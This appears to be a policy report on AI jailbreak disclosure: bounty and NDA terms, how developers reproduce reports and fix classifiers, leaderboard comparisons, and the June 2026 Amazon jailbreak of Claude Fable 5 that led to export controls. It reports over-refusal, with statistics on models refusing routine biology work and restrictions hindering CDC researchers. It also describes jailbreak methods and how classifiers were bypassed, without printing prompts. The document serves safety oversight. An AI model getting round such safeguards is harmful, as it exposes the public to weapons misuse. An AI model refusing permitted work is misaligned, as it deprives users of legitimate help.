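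Anthropic's promise doesn't guarantee that the researcher's account will stay open, and it can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose services the researcher used. It may not cover jailbreakers at all, because Anthropic offers it for research "in accordance with this Policy", and the disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models. The bug bounty policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope. HackerOne's record of that policy has a field for a separate AI safe harbour, which is blank, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic refuses to offer one.

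A company that asks people to email it working jailbreaks would look foolish if it sued someone for sending one, but finders shouldn't have to rely on that. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence to its policies that extends safe harbour to jailbreaks sent to the listed addresses.

Accepted bounty participants are better protected because Anthropic gives them a model and authorises them to attack it, but they can't publish what they find. An outsider who signs nothing is freer to publish but has no clear permission to test. Of the existing routes, the open cyber programme comes closest to offering both permission to test and freedom to publish.

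### What the British agencies recommend

In September 2025, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic launched new bounties, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, considered how far ordinary software practice could help. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces their joint guidance on "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar failures. Professional Security reports that the agencies drew partly on AISI's experience of judging one of Gray Swan's public contests.

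Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their principles. A developer should define the scope clearly so participants know what counts as success. Before inviting outsiders, it should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing conversations.

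OpenAI's fixed set of questions gives participants a clear target, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its grading rubric. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, Google's thumbs-down button and xAI's automated reply give people who report a jailbreak no way to track their report.

The agencies welcomed the bounties but warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that a developer needs good basic security first. They added that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left several questions open, including how public a programme should be, what incentives participants need, and how companies should handle an attack that works on several models.

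Software companies have since found out how much work it can take to sort reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source software bounty for the rest of the year. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had announced in January that they would end their own bounty.

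A jailbreak programme could have the same problem. Anyone can produce an alarming screenshot, but it may take a biologist to tell whether the answer in it is accurate and dangerous. Real findings may also be rare when safeguards are strong. SC Media reports that participants in a bounty on Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found only two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. If an open channel attracted similar effort, its staff might spend most of their time on reports that contained no real jailbreak.

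This is a fair reason to choose participants in advance. Anthropic (2025) said it ran an earlier bounty by invitation only so that it could give timely feedback. But the same reason doesn't justify silencing participants afterwards, since staff have to check a report whether or not its author has signed an NDA. A developer can also reduce the load on an open channel by requiring reports to be reproducible. In its general bug bounty, Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

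### Whether secrecy protects the public or the company

Anthropic has a sound reason to control some details of jailbreaks it has fixed. A published jailbreak can stay useful to attackers after a fix, and one that gets a model to help with a biological weapon could do much more harm than an ordinary software flaw. Bounty participants also see the test questions, which show what the developer most wants to keep from attackers.

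But the rule covers much more than those details. Without consent, a participant can't even say that they found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took six weeks to block it. An attacker would learn little from that, but customers and governments would learn how well the safeguards had held up and how quickly the company had responded. The company might also be embarrassed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to suppress such facts because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing.

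On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know about, but it also lets a company lower a jailbreak's severity rating by keeping its finder quiet.

Strict terms may also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a technology forum, complained about OpenAI's agreement. One was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, but those who do may still find working jailbreaks and have no agreement about what to do with them.

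Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its biological one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is because the Fable 5 affair put the company under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous, and the timing supports them. Another explanation, which reflects better on Anthropic, is that security teams can use a published cyber finding to defend themselves, while the public can do little with a biological one. Either way, Anthropic has decided that it can handle some dangerous jailbreaks by agreeing a publication date with the finder, without an NDA.

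Better terms would keep hazardous details secret but let finders publish facts about the company's performance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule would do this by letting finders publish a general description of the jailbreak, without full prompts or harmful answers, after a fix or a set period. It would also let them tell governments and other affected developers. A developer could reasonably require that its test questions and the design of its classifiers stay permanently secret too. The finder could still publish the name of the model, the breadth of the jailbreak, and the dates of the report and the fix.

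Disclosure rules should also cover rejected reports. If a company decides that a submission is not a serious jailbreak, it has little safety reason to stop the finder from saying that the submission was rejected, unless it duplicates an earlier report of a real jailbreak. Letting finders say this would give them some recourse while companies still grade the reports themselves.

The remaining problem is that participants need Anthropic's consent to speak. Anthropic can currently withhold it without giving a reason, and there is no published date after which participants may speak without it. When Anthropic reports flaws in other companies' software, it does not give those companies the same power. It sets timelines, which until the end of 2026 include a 90-day disclosure period. A jailbreak may need a different period, but a developer that wants a longer silence could at least be required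 to tell the finder which detail is still dangerous.

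## How does a developer turn a report into a fix?

After receiving a jailbreak report, a developer has to confirm that the jailbreak works, judge how dangerous the answers it produces are, choose a fix and check that the fix works. Developers have described parts of this process, but outside testers, who face many of the same problems, have explained their methods in more detail.

### Reproducing the jailbreak

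A useful report includes the complete prompts and answers, along with the exact model, product, date and settings, so that staff can repeat the conversation. Settings can greatly change how often a jailbreak works. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which the technology company Cisco let attackers keep trying over several turns of a conversation. They succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but only about half as often when its reasoning mode was on. If a finder leaves out that setting, staff might test the model with reasoning on and wrongly conclude that the jailbreak doesn't work.

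The date matters because developers change safeguards without renaming the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on many models. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). If a reported jailbreak fails on the current version, staff should try the version that was running on the reported date. If it works there, the finder was right, and an unrelated change may have since blocked the jailbreak.

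Models also answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten. Staff who try it ten times have about a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time, and they need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A finder who reports how many attempts it took can keep them from giving up too early.

### Judging the answers

Once staff have reproduced the jailbreak, they have to decide whether the answers would help anyone do harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, describes one way to decide. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it gave specific, usable guidance on the original request. If the question was technical, the answer also had to be detailed enough for an expert to check. Labellers ignored the tone of the opening,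 since an answer can begin with an apology and still give the guidance, or begin agreeably and contain nothing.

The team also built automated graders and compared them with human labels on 600 answers. The graders agreed with the humans 89% of the time and rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and about a third of those in biology. Such graders are good enough to rank models, because they make similar mistakes on each one. But a developer that used them to screen incoming reports would reject many real jailbreaks.

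FAR.AI's labellers were experienced attackers, not chemists or biologists, and they didn't check whether the answers were correct. A developer needs its own experts to check them. It also needs to know whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, which is why Anthropic tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report.

### Which requests should the classifier have stopped?

When a request gets through, staff can't call it a failure until they know whether the developer wanted to block that request. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers use to sort requests. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

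| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
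| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

In the high-risk category, a security consultant and a criminal may type the same words. A classifier usually can't detect from the request whether the system's owner has given permission, which is what separates the two.

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution, and this band of requests is called the safety margin. It overlaps heavily with the low-risk category but also includes some benign requests, and Anthropic counts blocks of those as false positives. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

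Finding a software flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so some requests will become low-risk as those models improve.

### Choosing a remedy

The fastest remedy is to ban the accounts that used the jailbreak. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade, and that OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. But banned users may return under other names, and the jailbreak still works for everyone else.

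A developer can also quickly block the reported wording, or text that closely resembles it. This block rarely lasts, because an attacker can reword the prompt. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques they collected instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. Blocking the wording is still useful while engineers work on a better fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

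Restricting access can be almost as fast, and the protection lasts as long as the developer keeps the restriction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which protected against undiscovered jailbreaks but shut out legitimate biologists. In the longer term, it plans to give verified researchers more access.

Retraining a classifier takes longer than adding a pattern block. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, it rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Anthropic says this took several weeks. The cyber classifier it trained after Amazon's report took about three weeks. A retrained classifier should stay effective longer than a pattern block because it learns from many examples and can recognise some wordings it has never seen, though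 a sufficiently unusual wording may still get through.

Changing the model itself so that it refuses is usually the most disruptive fix, because the developer has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at other tasks. But it adds a second layer of protection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) argues that the model's own refusals remain important because an attacker may get past the classifiers, or the developer may switch them off for trusted users.

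SecureBio's test also shows how fast such a change can be before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, including a serious weakness. With the biological classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one with its classifiers off refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. No customer had been exposed to the weakness, because the versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout.

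### The cost of a stricter classifier

A developer can also make a classifier stricter without retraining it, by lowering the level of suspicion at which it blocks a request. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. After a jailbreak report, the developer retunes it to catch 99% of the harmful requests, but it now wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones.

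| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 | +19,980 |

The developer blocks about 500 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 500 times as much damage as a mistaken block. This is easy to believe when the answer helps with a biological weapon, but much harder when it helps with a simple hacking tool. The damage from a mistaken block also depends on what happens to the blocked user. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so a mistaken block does less damage than a flat refusal would.

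The change would also slow down a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts to get a harmful request past the old classifier and 100 after the change. The extra failures would give the developer's monitors more chances to detect the attack. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

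Mistaken blocks can also cause harm. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at spotting danger. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and surrounding software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and many refused legitimate work at least as often as hidden hazards. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, but that doesn't explain why so many models refused the wrong tasks.

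A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. Anthropic says its revised biology classifier sends about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model and still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions. The results come from Anthropic's own testing, and the word "generally" allows for some loss of protection.

### Blocking one prompt or closing the class

To block the whole class of attacks that a reported prompt belongs to, engineers have to find the method behind it and generate variants. They can't test every variant. Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and calculated that these could form more than 100 million distinct attacks. They recommend turning each jailbreak that testers find into a reusable template and including it in later tests, which would also show whether an update has brought the weakness back.

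A retest can distinguish the two kinds of fix if it includes variants that the engineers did not use in training. In another invented case, a reported prompt and a hundred rewordings of it each unlock 40% of forbidden requests, and after the fix the reported prompt unlocks none. If the rewordings still unlock 35%, the developer has blocked one prompt, whereas a drop to 2% means it has blocked most of the class. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the fix writes the rewordings, because an engineer who knows what the classifier learned may unconsciously write ones it can catch.

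The retest should also cover other subjects. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the four other fields it tested, FAR.AI found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI seems to have made the model safer on biology without blocking the underlying jailbreak methods.

Developers need to test long conversations separately. In Cisco's tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded a few per cent of the time with a single prompt but nearly 25% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of the 15 models in conversation, at about 8%. These models are now old, but a developer that retests only single prompts could still miss the same kind of weakness.

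When SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra, the updated model refused every request in the test that had exposed the problem. This confirms that OpenAI fixed the reported behaviour, but only a test on different requests would show how far the improvement extends.

Staff should then tell the finder whether they reproduced the jailbreak, what they changed and when. They should also invite the finder to attack the fix, as OpenAI did with AISI. If staff reject the report, they should explain whether they couldn't reproduce the jailbreak or whether it worked but produced nothing dangerous, because the finder can solve the first problem by sending better evidence.

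### What FAR.AI's comparison shows about known flaws

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is the best public evidence on how many known weaknesses developers leave unfixed. Most of its techniques came from public sources, although according to the technical report, the team developed a small number itself.

A computer assembled 1,000 attacks at random from the building blocks, and one experienced tester designed another 500. The team tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a field, the team tried it on 24 new ones. The team then tried the attacks that passed this second round on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least three quarters of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

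| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok, 77% of the attacks one expert designed were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, and on Gemini 46% were, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

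The zeros are less conclusive. Even among random attacks of this type, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could plausibly produce no successes in 1,000 attempts. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, such as the one AISI developed in February, because they cost much more to run. These are often the most effective attacks on well-defended models.

The comparison can't establish that disclosure explains the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for some jailbreaks, and Google and SpaceXAI, which do not. It covers only four companies, and the two that pay also differ from the others in ways that could explain the result. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. A company that takes misuse seriously is likely to build better classifiers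 and also to open a bounty, even if the bounty contributes little.

These results are also limited as evidence for better reporting channels, because most of the techniques were already public. Google and SpaceXAI could have found them without any reports. At least with these attacks, their problem was that they had not acted on available information. A reporting channel would help with jailbreaks that only the finder knows about, but FAR.AI's test provides little evidence about those.

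FAR.AI does testing work for developers, so it may have a financial interest in some of the companies it ranks. It describes its methods in enough detail to help outsiders judge the work, but withholds operational details that could enable misuse. It gave the companies an unredacted version before publication, so a later round could test whether Google and SpaceXAI blocked only the attacks they were shown or whole classes of similar attacks.

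### Newer results

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers more recent models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeds 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures are 6.2% and 2.9%. Google's model is still easier to jailbreak, but the gap is far smaller than a hundredfold. The smaller gap doesn't show that Google has caught up since July, because Gray Swan counts any successful attempt, whereas FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most of the requests in a field.

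The company's November contest produced a wider range. Entrants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. Because a developer can't train on the exact questions, a better score is more convincing evidence of a fix than a published prompt that no longer works.

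Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it tests. When it raised $40 million in May, Gray Swan (2026) advertised that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used its services. Gray Swan (2026) says it keeps its private evaluations for developers separate from its public ones and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

Government testing also suggests that sustained work on safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other, though AISI still found vulnerabilities.

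## Why did one partner's report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic shut the model off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, the US government had learned of it, and the Commerce Department had imposed an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model. The two sides largely agree on the sequence in the table, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

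| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff arrive in Washington |
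| 16 June | The Washington talks end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

### From Amazon to the White House

Amazon had a lot to lose from the shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 15 June that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic.

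Three days later, Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon had "promptly notified Anthropic", but they gave no date. Their sources say Jassy brought up the jailbreak on 11 June, during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

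Other reports make Amazon's contact with officials sound more deliberate. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios doesn't name those companies or describe what they had found.

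Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. This is consistent with the claim that officials asked for Amazon's opinion, but doesn't confirm it.

### The ultimatum

On Friday 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Officials then asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to the company said the request came around noon, Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and Anthropic had offered other senior staff in the meantime.

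The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Ninety minutes is enough to switch off a model, but the new classifier that eventually blocked the jailbreak took nearly three weeks. Anthropic might have been able to block the reported wording that afternoon, but it could not have produced a lasting fix, so in practice the government was asking it to withdraw the model.

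Anthropic did not withdraw it, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026).

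The order didn't mention American users, but US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign. It therefore shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that lawmakers did not design for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic complied, but said in its statement that night that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

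### What Amazon's researchers had shown

In mid-June, Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty veteran who founded Luta Security, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Anthropic had sent it to her privately before the directive and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got its help by making the kind of requests defenders make every day, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider any of this a bypass of the safeguards.

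Anthropic agrees that the work was routine and defensive, but accepts that its safeguards should have blocked the request. It calls the case borderline because the request fell within the classifiers' safety margin. In one instance, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

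These results support Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak gave Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. But because weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's test, the test couldn't show whether the same technique would make Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is a narrower claim than saying it could not. To find out whether it could, someone would have to try it on much harder code and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic's post of 30 June doesn't describe such a test.

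About 100 security professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. They argued that AI models had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year, and that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at either. Alex Stamos, the first signatory and a former security chief at Facebook, said, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." Moussouris notes that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals thought about the policy and about other models, but it isn't an independent review of the jailbreak.

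### The administration's case

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's position in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

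Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account is second-hand. He was also already a critic of Anthropic, and had accused it the previous October of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

His argument still has some force. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the most dangerous cyber capabilities from the public. Amazon had apparently got past some of them within two days of the release. (AISI had found a jailbreak within hours in tests that Anthropic reported in Fable 5's model card.) A government that had just heard this from one of Anthropic's closest partners had reason to worry about what a hostile state might find in a month.

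But Sacks assumes that an attacker who gets past the safeguards once can get everything they block. Anthropic's classifiers judge each request separately, so a technique that gets a routine repair request through may fail on a request to break into a network. Nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique got the model to give the more dangerous kind of help.

Whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak may depend on what the government meant by a fix. According to Cai and Haslett, Amodei defended the safeguards and told officials that the bypass was specific and less risky than a broad jailbreak. He evidently declined to withdraw the model that afternoon, but this doesn't show that he would have refused to train a new classifier, which Anthropic later did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved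 to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated".

### Earlier distrust and the reports about China

Besides the jailbreak, the administration objected to who had been given early access to Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access. They then learned that about 50 others had already received it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access, according to a person close to Anthropic.

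Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls at that point, but others in the administration urged caution. When Amazon's warning came, officials saw it as the latest in a series of lapses. Before lifting the controls, they wanted stronger protections on Fable 5 and a full account of who had received Mythos, which was unrelated to the jailbreak.

The parties also disagree about this earlier episode. In mid-June the White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The person close to Anthropic told the Washington Post that the threat first came on 12 June, and that Anthropic had not withheld any partner's name. Some news accounts identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which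 said there was no basis for linking it with China.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group, how it got access or how the White House found out. The source may have been describing the South Korean case. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The article does not claim that anyone in China used Amazon's jailbreak, though some readers may have merged the two stories.

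Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the decision on Fable 5.

### How the model came back

Anthropic's fix was the retrained classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a more precise figure than the one in Anthropic's post.) In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

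Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she underestimated how well a classifier could block the technique. But the extra false alarms during ordinary coding support her second prediction.

It is less clear how much the fix improved safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that the classifier only intercepts the request. Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Someone who repeated Amazon's test might therefore still get the help. The classifier is useful mainly if it also stops people from using the technique on harder code, where Fable 5 can do things that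 Opus 4.8 can't.

CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended, but its judgement that they were "extraordinarily strong" is known only through Anthropic. Anthropic's wording suggests that the judgement covered the old safeguards as well as the new. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the protections that the department had treated as a national security risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he didn't describe what the tests had found.

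Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### What Anthropic promised

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the US government:

1. It will give designated agencies early access to models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
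2. It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. It will also send the government its reports on threats before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under Trump's executive order of 2 June.
3. It will create teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
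4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The second promise is the most relevant to the events of June, but it doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic disputed that officials should know about serious jailbreaks, but Anthropic considered this one minor. Under the new terms, Anthropic could still decide that a similar finding was too minor to report, and officials could again hear of it from someone else.

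Anthropic's announcement also contains no matching promise from the government to show a developer officials' evidence, or to give it a minimum time to respond, before restricting a model. Anthropic said it wanted strong regulation that would give users more certainty and apply equally to every leading developer.

### The episode as disclosure

If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon followed the first rule of coordinated disclosure by contacting the developer promptly. Anthropic also had good technical evidence. By 12 June it had a written report, had seen a demonstration of the technique and had asked an outside expert for a second opinion.

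Anthropic did not know the government's reasoning. It said that night that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it "believed" to be the basis of the directive. It had to guess whether the NSA had found something worse than Amazon had, or whether calls from other companies had influenced the decision. Without that information, it couldn't properly answer the government's concerns.

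Anthropic also had very little time before the directive. Even if Amazon reported the jailbreak on the day Fable 5 was released, Anthropic had only three days, and it had a little over four hours after the 1 p.m. call.

The finding didn't stay confidential for long either. Anthropic outlined the technique in its statement on 12 June, and by 15 June Moussouris and the press had published more detail, two weeks before the new classifier was ready. This probably did little harm, because Fable 5 was offline and other models would do the same work without a jailbreak. But if Fable 5 had stayed in service, anyone could have tried the technique on it.

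According to Kahn, Axios quoted an unnamed source who said the administration regarded Moussouris, who gave the second opinion, as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have inflamed the dispute. Neither side had a reviewer the other trusted. Moussouris has strong credentials, but Anthropic had chosen her, and the administration relied on the NSA, whose analysis it did not publish.

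The rule with the best chance of changing the outcome would have required a neutral body to reproduce the reported jailbreak, and try the same tasks on other companies' models, before the government could order a withdrawal. On 26 June, CNAS proposed a process like this, run by CAISI and the NSA. Anthropic had already checked by the evening of 12 June that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, so CAISI could probably have done the same over a weekend. Instead, it ran its tests only after customers had lost the model.

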